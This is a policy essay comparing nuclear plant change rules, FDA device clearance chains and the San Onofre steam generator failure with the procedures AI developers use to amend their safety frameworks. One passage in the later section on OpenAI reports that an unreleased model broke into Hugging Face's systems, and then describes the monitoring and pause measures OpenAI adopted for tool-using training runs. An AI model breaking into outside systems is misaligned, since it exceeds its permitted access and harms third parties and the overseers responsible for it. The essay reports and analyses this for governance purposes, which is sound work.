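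The EPA has since proposed to withdraw or weaken most of these additions, in *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026). One option would drop the new audit requirement. The other would require third-party audits only at plants with two reportable accidents in five years, and would end that requirement after ten years. The agency estimates that the whole proposal would save more than $200 million a year, and it expected to issue a final rule in late 2026.

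According to National Law Review, one of the EPA's aims is to remove burdens where no specific data show that a requirement reduces accidental releases. That is a fair test for an expensive requirement, but the EPA would drop the audits before most plants had to carry them out. Those audits could have supplied some of the missing data on whether plants review their own changes properly.

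## How small permitted changes add up

When a rule permits small increases in risk, a firm can make many that add up to a large one. The NRC permits "minimal" increases, and its commissioners directed that the word should mean something greater than negligible (NRC, 1999).

In a hypothetical plant, if ten changes in a row each raise the frequency of an accident by 10 percent, the frequency ends up about 2.6 times as high as it started (1.1^10). Engineers who expected the accident once in 500 years would then expect it about once in 193 years. It would probably still count as an accident not expected in the life of the plant, so the NRC's broad frequency classes might not reveal the increase.

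Increases in radiation dose add up differently because operators may use only 10 percent of the remaining gap to the limit with each change. After ten changes that each use the full 10 percent, about 35 percent of the original gap remains (0.9^10).

This was one of three definitions of a minimal dose increase in the NRC's 1998 proposal to amend the Code of Federal Regulations. The first would have allowed a fixed 0.5 rem per change, and the second 10 percent of the limit, dropping to 5 and then 1 percent as the dose rose. The NRC described each option for a single change. The table shows what would happen if an operator repeatedly used the full allowance, starting from 25 rem with a limit of 300 rem and no lower guideline.

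| Largest increase per change | Dose after 10 changes (rem) | Dose after 20 changes (rem) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 rem | 30 | 35 |
| 10, 5 or 1 percent of the limit, depending on the current dose | 250 | 280 |
| 10 percent of the remaining gap (adopted) | 204 | 267 |

Under the adopted rule, the dose can never pass the limit, but successive changes can use up most of the gap between them. Only the fixed allowance would have kept the total increase small, and most commenters preferred the third option. For some accidents, the NRC's lower guideline stops the series of changes much sooner. The guideline for damage to fuel during handling is 75 rem, and an operator starting at 25 rem would reach it on the second change.

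The rule for equipment failures has no comparable limit. The industry's guidelines treat anything up to a doubling in the likelihood of a malfunction as minimal, and ten doublings would multiply it by about 1,000. Engineering codes and commitments to redundancy would probably stop any operator before that point, but they are separate protections, and the doubling test alone would allow every step.

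### Why the total is hard to see

Paragraph (c)(3) of the eCFR's *§ 50.59 Changes, tests, and experiments* treats the FSAR as already including the effects of changes evaluated since its last update. An operator planning its tenth change therefore compares it with a plant that already has the first nine. If each change raises the total by 10 percent, the comparison accurately shows a 10 percent increase but omits the 136 percent increase from the first nine changes.

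The NRC explained in the preamble to its 1999 amendment of the Code of Federal Regulations that it wanted decisions to rest on the most complete and accurate information. An engineer who judged a new pump against a cooling system that the plant had since altered could miss a dangerous interaction between the two. Operators of research reactors do not have to submit FSAR updates, but they already had to judge changes against the facility as it existed, not as the original report described it.

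Two commenters worried that the paragraph would require them to search all their past evaluations for the most conservative result and use that as the baseline. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission assured them that it would not. An earlier change matters only if it made the final safety analysis report inaccurate in a way that is relevant to the new change.

A baseline can serve two purposes. Engineers need a description of the plant as it is today to predict what a change will do, but they need the original description, or at least the original results, to find out how much the plant has changed since the regulator accepted it. The updated FSAR serves the first purpose well and is nearly useless for the second unless someone compares it with an old copy.

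Uncertainty makes the problem worse, because ten increases in accident frequency might each be too small for engineers to detect, and so count as minimal, even though their sum would be obvious. The NRC's example of the 0.1 rem allowance for calculation error also does not make clear whether an operator could use the allowance again after updating the final safety analysis report (FSAR).

### How the NRC answered the objection

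In 1998 the NRC itself raised the concern that several minimal changes could together produce an unacceptable result, and it proposed that operators report more about the effects of their changes. Each FSAR update would have had to describe the net effect of all changes since the previous update on accident probabilities, doses and equipment performance.

Many commenters called this burdensome and unnecessary. They expected to have to do extra evaluations of cumulative effects, or to quantify increases their engineers had judged only in words. They also pointed out that existing rules already required operators who had done a calculation to add the new result to the FSAR.

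The NRC agreed and dropped the proposal. It explained in 1999 that the burden was not warranted, given the specific criteria it had adopted and the existing requirements for updates.

The first part of that answer is fairly strong for doses and for the barriers around the fuel, because an operator that keeps making changes eventually reaches a numerical limit. It is weaker for accident frequency and equipment malfunctions, which depend more on judgment. The second part does not answer the objection, because the NRC can read the current dose in an update but would have to look up the earlier editions to learn that the dose had been rising for 20 years.

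The commenters had a point about numbers, though, because if ten engineers each write that a change causes no discernible increase, nobody can add up their conclusions. The proposal would also have been less useful than it seemed. Each report would have covered only the changes since the previous update, so NRC staff would still have had to add the reports together themselves.

The NRC also considered applying its margin test to "the net effect of multiple changes", but this wording disappeared along with the margin test.

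### Chains of medical devices

Medical devices provide some evidence of what happens when regulators compare each new version with a recent one. In the 510(k) process, the FDA clears a device by comparing it with an older one, which it may have cleared by comparing it with a still older one, and so on. The chain can end with a device that was on sale before Congress introduced the system in 1976 and that the FDA never reviewed. In *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011), an Institute of Medicine committee concluded that clearance therefore does not generally show that a device is safe or effective.

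Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013) traced one such history in *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant*. DePuy recalled the implant, the ASR XL, in 2010 after many patients needed it replaced. Its ancestry went back more than five decades and included 95 devices. They form a branching family tree because a maker can compare different parts of its device with different predecessors. This arguably makes the problem worse, since each part may resemble something familiar while the combination is new.

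The hip implant is a single case, and the researchers chose it because it had failed. Kadakia, Dhruva and colleagues (2023) took a more systematic approach in *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations*. They identified 156 devices cleared through the 510(k) route that had Class I recalls (the FDA's most serious kind) between 2017 and 2021. They found the comparison devices for 127 of these, and 56 of the 127 (44 percent) had relied on a device that also had a Class I recall.

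Makers had used 104 of the recalled devices to support 265 newer ones, and 50 of the 104 had at least one descendant with a Class I recall. Devices with a Class I recall were 6.4 times as likely as matched devices to have such a descendant (95 percent confidence interval 3.6 to 11.4).

That is a large difference, but it does not show that the comparisons caused the recalls. Some types of device are riskier than others, and matching may not fully correct for that. Makers often compare a new device with their own older one, so one company's poor quality control could explain both recalls. The study is also better evidence that flaws pass from one device to the next than that small differences add up, because a fault in the first device can persist through ten accurate comparisons without getting worse.

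A recall does not by itself stop makers from using a device as a comparison. In 2023, FDA draft guidance encouraged makers to choose devices without design-related recalls or unresolved safety problems. This would help with inherited faults, but a maker could follow it and still rely on a very long chain of earlier comparisons.

### Drift toward an accident

In *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997), the Danish safety researcher Rasmussen offered a general explanation of why small changes tend to move work in the same direction. He described work as taking place within three boundaries. Beyond the first, the organization loses too much money; beyond the second, its staff have too much to do; and beyond the third, the work becomes unsafe. Managers cut costs to stay away from the first boundary, and staff find easier ways to do the job to stay away from the second. Both responses move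 the work toward the third.

People constantly notice the first two boundaries because budgets and tired colleagues are hard to ignore. The safety boundary is usually invisible until someone crosses it, and backup systems can make it even harder to see. If a plant has three layers of protection, one team can weaken its own layer with no visible effect, and may not know that another team has done the same.

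If changes were as likely to reduce risk as to raise it, many would cancel out, and the ten increases in a row in the arithmetic above would be rare. Rasmussen's theory gives a reason to expect more increases than reductions, at least where firms choose their own changes and pay for them.

The best-known case is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of its booster rockets. In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, the sociologist Vaughan (1996) showed how engineers came to accept damage to these rings. Hot gas was not supposed to erode them, but after a flight in 1981 the engineers found erosion, studied it and concluded that the ring would still have sealed the joint. Later flights brought more damage, and each time the engineers found reasons to treat it as an acceptable risk.

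Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance". She did not think the managers had knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. The engineers had mostly followed NASA's procedures, which included formal reviews of the damage before later flights. Physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission that investigated the accident, objected to an argument used in those reviews. The rings had eroded by about a third of the depth at which tests suggested they would fail, and NASA described this as a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that the design did not allow for any erosion, so the damage showed that something was wrong.

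One can object that drift explains accidents only in hindsight. After a disaster, an investigator can pick out the decisions that led toward it, but at the time they were mixed in with hundreds of others, including many sensible cost savings that never hurt anyone. Organizations that changed just as much without an accident are rarely written about. If a change were labeled "adaptation" when things went well and "drift" when they went badly, the theory would not help an engineer decide whether to approve it.

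The objection is a good reason not to treat every relaxation as a step toward disaster. It is weaker when someone has set a limit beforehand and can measure the distance to it. An operator can work out that its calculated dose has risen from 25 to 204 rem without knowing whether an accident will happen. The difficulty with the O-rings was partly that engineers stopped using the original limit of no erosion as the reference once they had accepted some erosion.

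### Four ways to limit the total

The simplest remedy is to keep a fixed reference version and compare each change with it as well as with the current version. The FDA asks for this in change control plans. The hospital alarm's margin allows detection to fall by up to 3 percentage points in each comparison. If the maker compared each update only with the one before, ten updates could lower detection from 90 percent to about 60. Comparing each update with the original as well would keep detection from falling below 87 percent.

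A fixed reference takes more work for a reactor. Results from different calculation methods are not comparable, so operators would have to redo the calculations for the original plant each time they adopted a new method. A fixed reference used alone would also let an operator offset a later increase in risk with an old improvement, so it should be used alongside the comparison with the current plant.

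Comparing the first version of an AI developer's written safety framework with the latest one takes almost no effort, and anyone can do it, although somebody still has to decide which version should be the reference.

A second remedy is a cumulative risk budget, which caps the total increase in risk instead of the increase from each change. The nearest nuclear model is Regulatory Guide 1.174, the NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018). It covers changes to a plant's license or approved safety basis that need the agency's consent, not the changes that operators make alone under 50.59. Under the guide, increases in risk should be small, the plant should keep enough safety margin and layers of protection, and the operator should monitor the effects.

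According to the guide, the NRC could in theory have let operators use up more of the margin above the legal minimum of adequate protection. It chose a stricter policy because risk estimates are uncertain and new safety problems keep emerging even in a mature industry. The same reasoning applies to a series of small changes, since each one uses up margin that the plant might need for a problem nobody has found yet.

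A cap on total risk, however, can still let small changes add up to a large increase. The NRC's July 2026 proposal for 50.59 would limit each change to one extra case of core damage per two million years, and the plant's total to one per 10,000 years. Under those two limits alone, the operator of a plant that starts at one per 50,000 years could make about 160 changes of the largest permitted size, raising the risk fivefold before reaching the cap. A budget would instead limit the increase since a fixed date, perhaps to a tenth of the starting risk.

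Either version needs a model that can estimate how much risk each change adds, and any risk the model omits does not count toward the total. Managers may also come to feel entitled to use whatever remains of the budget.

Periodic full reviews avoid some of these difficulties because reviewers look at the whole plant instead of adding up estimates. The International Atomic Energy Agency recommends one about every ten years. The United States does not require them for power reactors, although the NRC does review a plant, concentrating on the aging of equipment, before extending its license beyond the original 40 years. Full reviews take a lot of expert time, which is largely why the Energy Department stopped reapproving its contractors' safety analyses every year. Full reviews can also miss gradual change if reviewers read only the current documents and ask whether the plant seems acceptable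 now.

The simplest remedy is to count changes. A regulator could require operators to review a safety analysis after, say, ten changes that affected it, however small the operator considered them. This needs no risk model, and it would work for changes that engineers can assess only qualitatively. But a count treats a trivial change and a nearly significant one alike, and it gives firms a reason to bundle several changes into one. The FAA avoids that incentive by considering an aircraft design change together with earlier relevant ones, though the 737 still reached its twelfth derivative on an amended certificate rather than a new one. Counting works best as a trigger for one of the other remedies, because someone still has to compare the result of all the changes with the version the regulator first accepted.

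## Inspection after the change, and the San Onofre steam generators

US operators screened about 475 changes per reactor each year and evaluated about five of them against the eight criteria, according to *NRC Inspector General Report on San Onofre failure and CFR50.59* (2014). That made roughly 49,000 screenings and evaluations a year across the country. The NRC could not review them all beforehand, so it relied on records, periodic reports and inspections to find faulty ones later.

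### Records and reports

The operator's written evaluation is the main evidence an inspector has, but 50.59 requires one only for changes that reach the evaluation stage. The rule does not require operators to document why other changes screened out, though the industry's guidelines call for this, with more detail for more important changes.

The Code of Federal Regulations requires operating plants to submit their summary reports at least every 24 months. A company building a reactor under a combined license, which covers both construction and operation, must report at least every six months until the NRC finds that the reactor is ready to run.

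NRC project managers were supposed to consider these summaries when they checked each FSAR update, a task meant to take about eight hours and be finished within 90 days. The inspector general looked at the latest updates for 21 plants. The project managers had checked five on time but finished nine others more than a year after receiving them. Only two of the 21 reviews mentioned changes made under 50.59. One project manager thought another group at headquarters read the summaries, and a second thought the summaries were for regional inspectors.

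An inspector can still use an unread report later as a dated list to work from, but until then the report probably does little to worry the operator.

### What inspectors sample

As of 2009, a team inspected each site's use of 50.59 every three years. The team spent about 200 hours reviewing 6 to 12 evaluations, 12 to 25 changes that the operator had screened out, and 5 to 15 permanent modifications. The inspectors chose the items that seemed most important to safety instead of drawing them at random.

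The NRC's *Comprehensive Engineering Team Inspection (CETI)* (2025), in effect since July 2025, covers 50.59 decisions as part of a broader inspection every four years. It budgets about 420 hours and 7 to 12 samples per site. Some samples are equipment or modifications, and a modification that includes a 50.59 evaluation can also count as a 50.59 sample. An NRC working group had proposed combining the inspections to save effort and to let one team follow a design change from start to finish. These figures are hard to compare with the old ones because the new inspection serves several purposes, but with a longer interval between inspections, a mistake can go unnoticed for longer.

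The best figure on wrong decisions is from an NRC staff review, which counted 138 findings in 12 years, all of low safety significance. The former head of the NRC's reactor regulation office took this as evidence that inspectors were catching mistakes and that the mistakes were not very serious.

The 138 findings are few compared with the number of screenings and evaluations over 12 years, but inspectors saw only a small share of those decisions. At the national average, a site with two reactors would produce about 30 evaluations and 2,850 screenings between inspections. At San Onofre in 2009, inspectors looked at 8 evaluations and 15 changes that had screened out. If they took similar samples at about 60 sites, they examined around 5,500 decisions in 12 years, and the findings would amount to about 2.5 percent of those. This crude estimate could overstate the overall error rate, because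 inspectors pick the riskier changes, or understate it, because they miss some errors.

### How the NRC grades a mistake

The NRC grades many inspection findings by color. Green means very low safety significance, white means low to moderate, and yellow and red mean higher. A "minor" violation ranks below green. The NRC may decide not to formally cite an operator for a green finding if the operator has entered the problem in its own program for correcting faults.

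The color depends heavily on how the mistake affected safety, so an operator that failed to seek required approval can expect a mild response if the change turned out to be harmless.

### New steam generators at San Onofre

Southern California Edison ran two working reactors at San Onofre, on the California coast. Each had two steam generators, in which hot water from the reactor flowed through thousands of thin metal tubes and boiled the water around them. The tube walls kept the reactor's radioactive water separate from the steam that drove the turbines.

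The original generators were wearing out, so Edison ordered four new ones from Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, in a project expected to cost about $680 million. Each new generator had 9,727 tubes instead of 9,350, a different tube alloy, and redesigned bars to stop the tubes from vibrating. In June 2006 Edison told the NRC that it planned to make the replacement under 50.59. This was normal, as 53 of the 65 plants with steam generators had replaced them under 50.59 since 1989, and only six had done so after a license amendment. Edison did need amendments for some related changes to its technical specifications, including the criteria for inspecting and repairing tubes.

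In its screening, Edison found three changes in calculation methods that needed a full evaluation. It marked the first seven criteria "N/A", answered "no" to the eighth, and concluded that it could install the generators without further approval.

Three NRC inspectors visited from August 24 to September 4, 2009, shortly before installation began at Unit 2, and found nothing wrong. The inspector who reviewed the steam generator documents spent two or three days on them. He had come to the job straight from college and was on roughly his second 50.59 inspection. One of his colleagues was still training to be an inspector.

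The inspector general later compared the same documents with the FSAR and found at least 14 changes in methods that the screening had left out. NRC specialists who reviewed the package at his request found unsupported claims, such as one that the new materials were a "vast improvement". One specialist said he would have told Edison in 2009 that its documentation was inadequate, though he still could not tell whether the change had needed a license amendment.

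The 2009 inspector said he would have searched each chapter of the FSAR for "steam generator" and read what came up. The NRC's *10 CFR 50.59 Changes, Tests and Experiments* (2001) had warned that operators who screened a change only by a word search could miss its indirect effects. The 14 methods were in a section on mechanical systems and components, so such a search might have missed some of them.

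### The leak and the closure

On January 31, 2012, a tube leaked at Unit 3, whose new generators had run for about 11 months, and the operators shut the reactor down. *Review of Lessons Learned from the San Onofre Steam Generator Tube Degradation* (Dapas, Dean and Tracy, 2015) gives Edison's estimate that a member of the public could have received 0.00005 millirem, against an annual limit of 100 millirem.

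The other tubes were more worrying. More than 100 had been rubbing against each other, and eight failed pressure tests, which meant they might have broken in some accidents. Unit 2, already shut for refueling, had two tubes with similar wear. The designers' computer model had predicted gentler flow conditions than the generators produced, and the flow shook the tubes into one another.

Edison proposed to run Unit 2 at no more than 70 percent power for up to 150 days and then inspect it again. In May 2013 an NRC licensing board ruled that the agency's process for deciding on a restart amounted to a license amendment, which would have let members of the public request a hearing. On June 7 Edison announced that it would close both reactors for good. The NRC's commissioners later vacated the ruling as moot.

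### Was Edison's decision wrong?

After the leak, a special inspection team found one minor violation of 50.59. Edison had switched to a different computer program for analyzing stress and had given the wrong reason for not needing approval. The inspectors decided that the switch was acceptable because the NRC had approved the program for "similar" uses elsewhere. The inspector general objected that the rule requires approval for the "intended application". The regional office replied that the change met the rule because the NRC had approved the program for the intended application when it licensed the Comanche Peak plant in Texas.

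The error that ruined the replacement generators was outside this dispute. It was in the model of how water and steam flowed through them, and the FSAR had never described the model used for the original generators. One of the inspectors explained that the report contained no flow method for Edison to depart from, so the eighth criterion did not apply. Edison could therefore use a new flow model without the NRC's approval.

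The second criterion, on the likelihood of malfunctions, might fit better. A former deputy head of the regional office believed that Edison had violated it, because the flow conditions and weak tube supports increased the likelihood of a failure more than minimally. Some of his colleagues disagreed, and others thought it unfair to penalize Edison for something it had not known. He said the office never settled the question because a petition from the environmental group Friends of the Earth and a separate NRC investigation were still pending.

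The NRC Office of the Inspector General concluded that there was "no assurance" that the 2009 inspectors had been right to accept Edison's decision. Dapas and other senior NRC managers defended the decision as consistent with the rule and described the documentation problems as "tangential" to the leak. They pointed out that an operator is supposed to verify a design before applying 50.59, and that this verification had failed.

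They were right that tidier documents would not have stopped the tubes from vibrating, but they had less basis for saying that Edison did not need an amendment. A few months earlier, the acting head of reactor regulation had told the inspector general that the NRC lacked the information to say whether the 14 missing methods belonged in the screening, and that he could not conclude whether an amendment had been needed.

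### Whether an amendment review would have caught the fault

The inspector general put this question to NRC officials, who disagreed.

| Official | Would a review have caught it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Head of the regional office, 2007–2013 | It would have raised the right questions | The design allowed steam to make up 95 percent of the flow by volume, and no other plant went above 90 |
| Deputy head of the regional office, 2010–2013 | Yes; the NRC would not have approved the design | The flow conditions were bad and the tube supports inadequate |
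| Deputy head of the regional office in 2014 | Doubtful | Reviewers may accept a model's output and would not find an error inside it |
| Acting head of reactor regulation in 2014 | No | The analysis might not have led reviewers to expect this kind of wear |
| Deputy executive director | Possibly | Reviewers would have looked at the issues behind the flaw |

The 95 percent figure is the best evidence that a review would have stopped the change, because a reviewer could have noticed it without finding the error in the model. However, the NRC had no rule limiting the proportion of steam, so if a reviewer had asked about the figure, Edison might have responded with more results from the same faulty model. The officials who were confident that the NRC would have refused the change also knew by then how the generators had failed.

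An amendment review would still have had a better chance of finding the problem than the inspection. Its reviewers would have worked from a detailed standard plan, and Edison would have had to satisfy them before it could install anything. The inspectors had a few days, in which they also had to check 34 other items. The NRC had a separate inspection for steam generator replacements, but only about 60 of its roughly 350 hours were for the design, including the 50.59 review.

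### When later inspection deters

An operator has more reason to be careful if it expects an inspector to find and penalize a bad decision. Inspectors first need records made before the change, since an operator that writes its reasons afterwards can fit them to the result. Edison made its records before the change, unlike Williams, which reviewed its valves in Louisiana afterwards. But Edison's records were incomplete, and by 2014 the NRC could not reconstruct what was missing. A rule requiring a short record of every screening decision would have helped, though at 475 screenings per reactor each year, many of those records would probably be perfunctory.

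The NRC had known of Edison's plan for San Onofre for three years, and its inspectors could question the engineers and ask for their calculations, so lack of access was not the problem.

The inspectors lacked the skill and time to use their access well. The NRC had no formal course on 50.59 inspections, and none of the three inspectors was an expert in the computer programs Edison had used. After the leak, an NRC researcher ran his own model of the generators, and it did not match Edison's. The agency evidently had people who could test the calculation, but nobody had asked them to before the tubes failed.

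Dapas and colleagues decided against adding hours for 50.59 inspections, which would have required a larger budget or cuts elsewhere. Instead, they chose better training and clearer guidance, and let regional offices request extra time for complicated changes. Training costs less, but an inspector with three days still won't have time to check a model of nearly 10,000 vibrating tubes.

The penalties were light. Edison received the minor violation for the flawed 50.59 evaluation. It received a white finding at Unit 3 for failing to verify the design, and a green one at Unit 2, where the same failure had not caused a leak. Losing both reactors cost Edison far more, but it would have lost them even if the NRC had approved the same faulty generators. The loss therefore gives other operators a strong reason to check their designs but almost no extra reason to ask for approval.

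Later inspection also works better when the operator can still reverse the change. By September 2009 Edison was about to cut open the Unit 2 containment building to bring in generators it had ordered five years earlier. An inspector with doubts would have had to hold up a project worth hundreds of millions of dollars over missing paperwork. There was more time to act on a problem at Unit 3, where installation did not start until October 2010. A finding at Unit 2 would have left a year to recheck the design. The two later inspections that might have covered Unit 3's generators left them out of their samples.

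Inspection after the fact would suit reversible changes much better than irreversible ones. An AI developer can restore an old safety framework in a day, but it cannot recall a model whose weights it published under a looser new one.

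## How AI safety frameworks may be changed now

A nuclear operator that wants to change its emergency plan must assess whether the change would make the plan less effective. Anthropic and OpenAI also have procedures for changing their safety frameworks, but these mostly cover who decides on a change and when the public finds out, and neither company has to establish whether a revision weakens its framework.

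OpenAI has two frameworks. The *Preparedness Framework*, last revised in April 2025, is its own policy for managing severe risks. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, covers what California and the EU require of it. OpenAI (2026) said when publishing the latter that the *Preparedness Framework* remained the foundation of its approach.

| | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework |
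|---|---|---|---|
| Who proposes a change | The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Not specified | Executives or the internal Safety Advisory Group |
| Who approves it | The board, in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust | The CEO or a delegate, on the advisory group's recommendation; the board may reverse the decision | Not specified; the legal department oversees the process |
| When the public must learn of it | By the day it takes effect | No deadline | Within 30 days after a material update |
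| Promised record of changes | A changelog | None, though the current version has a changelog | A changelog with reasons for material updates |
| Is a weaker text treated differently? | No | No, though safeguards may be lowered on set conditions if a rival lacks them | No |

### Anthropic's board and its trust

The Responsible Scaling Officer is the employee in charge of carrying out Anthropic's policy. The board consults the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, about amendments but does not need its agreement. The trust has some indirect influence because it appoints some of the directors.

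The trust has stronger powers elsewhere in the policy. Anthropic needs the trust's approval to choose outside reviewers for its risk reports. It also needs approval from both the board and the trust for any risk report that depends heavily on a "marginal risk" argument, meaning that its models add little danger because other companies' models already exist. The trust could block such a report, but it could not block an amendment that removed its power to do so. This seems backwards, because an amendment could be used to get around the trust's approval.

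Anthropic can also change how it applies the policy without amending it. In its review of the first year, it disclosed that it had replaced the placeholder tasks that the policy specified for testing how well a model could work on its own. On one reading, the policy required an amendment for this. The company thought the new tasks made a better test, and it may well have been right, but a nuclear operator would have had to compare the two methods before deciding that it could make the change without its regulator's approval.

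The second version of the policy mostly removed the problem by no longer specifying the tests. Anthropic instead had to make a case that a model was far enough from each threshold. It explained that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them in advance, which is a reasonable objection to listing tests in a policy. But Anthropic can adopt a more lenient test without changing the text that the board approved, and the NRC's eighth criterion is meant to catch that kind of change.

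At Anthropic, the officer who proposes amendments to the policy also decides how to interpret it. Someone has to, because no policy can anticipate every case. However, the company does not promise to publish these interpretations, so an outsider comparing two versions of the text could miss a change in how the company reads it.

### Promises about safeguards and promises about the text

Anthropic does treat weakening differently when it changes the safeguards themselves. If it departs from the safeguards described in a risk report, it must track and report the noteworthy changes. It also says it should make a "strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase risk.

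This resembles the nuclear rule's allowance for minimal increases, but it has no criteria for measuring the increase and no regulator to approve a larger one. It would give a critic a basis for objecting if, for example, Anthropic replaced its filters for dangerous requests with less reliable ones.

The amendment clause does not require the board to show that a change is safe, or even to acknowledge that it weakens the policy. The board could delete the promise about safeguards, and the company could then install the weaker filters without breaking its policy. The board would have to publish the deletion, which would probably attract criticism.

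The Frontier Safety Roadmap is easier to change than the policy because Anthropic sends it to the board and the trust but does not require either to approve revisions. Anthropic keeps old versions online, and its risk reports have to cover changes to the roadmap and any goals the company missed. In April 2026, having met a goal of launching several ambitious research projects, Anthropic replaced it with more detailed goals for the projects. A roadmap ought to work this way, but the harder case will be a goal that the company misses and then wants to relax.

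### What readers can compare

Anthropic has to record the differences between versions of its framework in its changelog, but the entries vary in how informative they are. The entry for version 2.0 describes 11 changes under separate headings and gives reasons for many of them. The entry for version 3.0, the largest revision so far, describes it as a comprehensive rewrite and refers the reader to a separate explanation.

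By May 2026 the company had also published marked-up text for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not for version 3.0. Version 3.0 was a complete rewrite, so marking it up would have produced only a page of crossed-out text followed by a page of new text. A list of the old commitments, saying whether the company had kept, changed or dropped each one, would have been more useful. Without it, this revision takes readers the most work to check, and it is also the one where they are most likely to miss something.

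Anthropic also decides how to describe the importance of its own changes. It called the changes in version 3.1 "mostly clarificatory" but acknowledged that some were substantive. Readers could check this description against the marked-up text, which is a good reason to publish a marked-up version with every revision.

About once a year, Anthropic has a third party review whether it followed the policy's main procedural commitments. The reviewer could presumably report that the board had failed to consult the trust, or that the company had published an amendment late. But the review covers only procedure, so a reviewer who thought a new threshold was too lenient would have no reason to say so.

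### Approval and reversal at OpenAI

Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee then decides. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can make decisions without the group's participation.

OpenAI's board can reverse a decision, but a change does not need its approval. At Anthropic, a revision cannot take effect unless the directors act.

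OpenAI promises to review the framework at least once a year but sets no deadline for publishing a revision. The April 2025 version lists 12 key changes from its predecessor. This list is about as informative as Anthropic's better changelog entries, but the update procedure does not commit OpenAI to including one in the next version.

The framework does contain one test for lowering safeguards. If another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements in that area. It must first rigorously confirm what the other developer has done. It must also

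- judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- acknowledge publicly that it is making the adjustment; and
- keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support this claim.

This works somewhat like a change control plan for a medical device, since OpenAI set the conditions before it had a particular change to justify. But no regulator authorized the conditions, and OpenAI gave no measure for "meaningfully." If the other developer has almost no safeguards, OpenAI could remove most of its own and still meet the last condition, because it would still be the more careful of the two. The first condition would have to prevent that, and it depends on OpenAI's own judgment.

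The section on changes in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is titled "Update and approval process", but it does not name anyone who must approve an update. The legal department determines which updates are necessary. Material updates go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of OpenAI Ireland "for oversight", which could mean that the directors may object or only that they receive notice. OpenAI does not define "material", so a change that its lawyers consider immaterial need not go to the directors or come with published reasons.

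### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

OpenAI's highest capability threshold, "Critical", covers models that could create a new kind of severe threat. In April 2025 the company wrote that it expected to update its Preparedness Framework before any of its models reached that threshold.

In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On August 7, OpenAI determined that another unreleased model, Astra, might have Critical abilities in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, said the company would "evolve" its safety framework and intended to involve outside organizations, but gave no date. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewrite was already under way.

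On September 1, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level. The announcement, *Path to Astra*, still linked to the April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework. Four weeks later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* mentioned work on a framework for safety cases like those UK offshore operators write. OpenAI described its safety reviews again in November, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), but it does not seem to have published a replacement for the Preparedness Framework by then.

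OpenAI had said that it expected an update before the first Critical model, but had not promised one. It also tightened its practices without waiting for the new text. By August it was monitoring all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) in which its more capable models used tools. If the monitoring system found a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff had 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm, or they were expected to pause the activity. By November the company was also reviewing safety before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before it moved to outside users.

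It would have been foolish to delay these measures until the Preparedness Framework was rewritten, but the framework now describes only part of what OpenAI does. Millstone's safety analysis was also out of date, but the plant's operators had become less cautious than their documents described, whereas OpenAI has apparently become more cautious than its framework describes.

The gap could matter if OpenAI later wants to relax the new measures. The company estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored, so it will have a financial reason to cut back. Because it announced the measures in blog posts, it could probably loosen them without amending the framework, and outsiders would have to notice that a later post differed from an earlier one. Adding the measures to the framework would give people a baseline for judging later changes.

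### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. Large developers must publish a framework and review it at least once a year. A developer that materially modifies its framework must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including when a developer fails to follow its own framework.

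California can therefore penalize a developer for breaking a promise, but the developer can usually avoid the penalty by changing the promise first. The act requires a framework to cover subjects such as capability thresholds and cybersecurity, so a developer could not delete its thresholds, but it could raise them because the act does not set a maximum. No official has to approve the new text, and the public may not see it until a month after the change.

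The justification could be useful, but the act does not require the developer to compare the old and new levels of protection. A sentence like Anthropic's about following the threat of concern more closely might satisfy the requirement.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Legislators amended it to follow California's act closely, and it does not let a regulator veto revisions either.

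The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Signatories must keep a changelog that explains how and why they updated their frameworks. They must also give the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, unredacted access to an updated framework within five business days of confirming it.

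The AI Office can thus see a revision sooner than California requires, and in more detail than the public does. It cannot refuse the revision in advance, but the Commission can ask the developer for information, demand measures to reduce a serious risk, and fine a developer that breaks the act. These powers give the Commission some leverage after a revision, which makes the EU arrangement the closest of the three to the FDA's notices. Unlike a drug maker in the 30-day tier, the developer does not have to wait before going ahead.

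### Which framework the law covers

These duties do not necessarily apply to the frameworks that outsiders discuss most. OpenAI has designated its Frontier Governance Framework, not its Preparedness Framework, as the one that California's SB 53 requires. Anthropic likewise addresses the law's requirements in compliance frameworks separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy.

Suppose OpenAI narrowed the definition of a Critical cyber capability in the Preparedness Framework but left the similar definition in its Frontier Governance Framework alone. If the company is right about which document SB 53 covers, it would not have to publish a justification for the change. It would still have to follow the governance framework, so the change might have little effect where the two frameworks overlap. The effect would be larger where the Preparedness Framework commits the company to more than the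 legal minimum, and the company can withdraw those commitments most easily.

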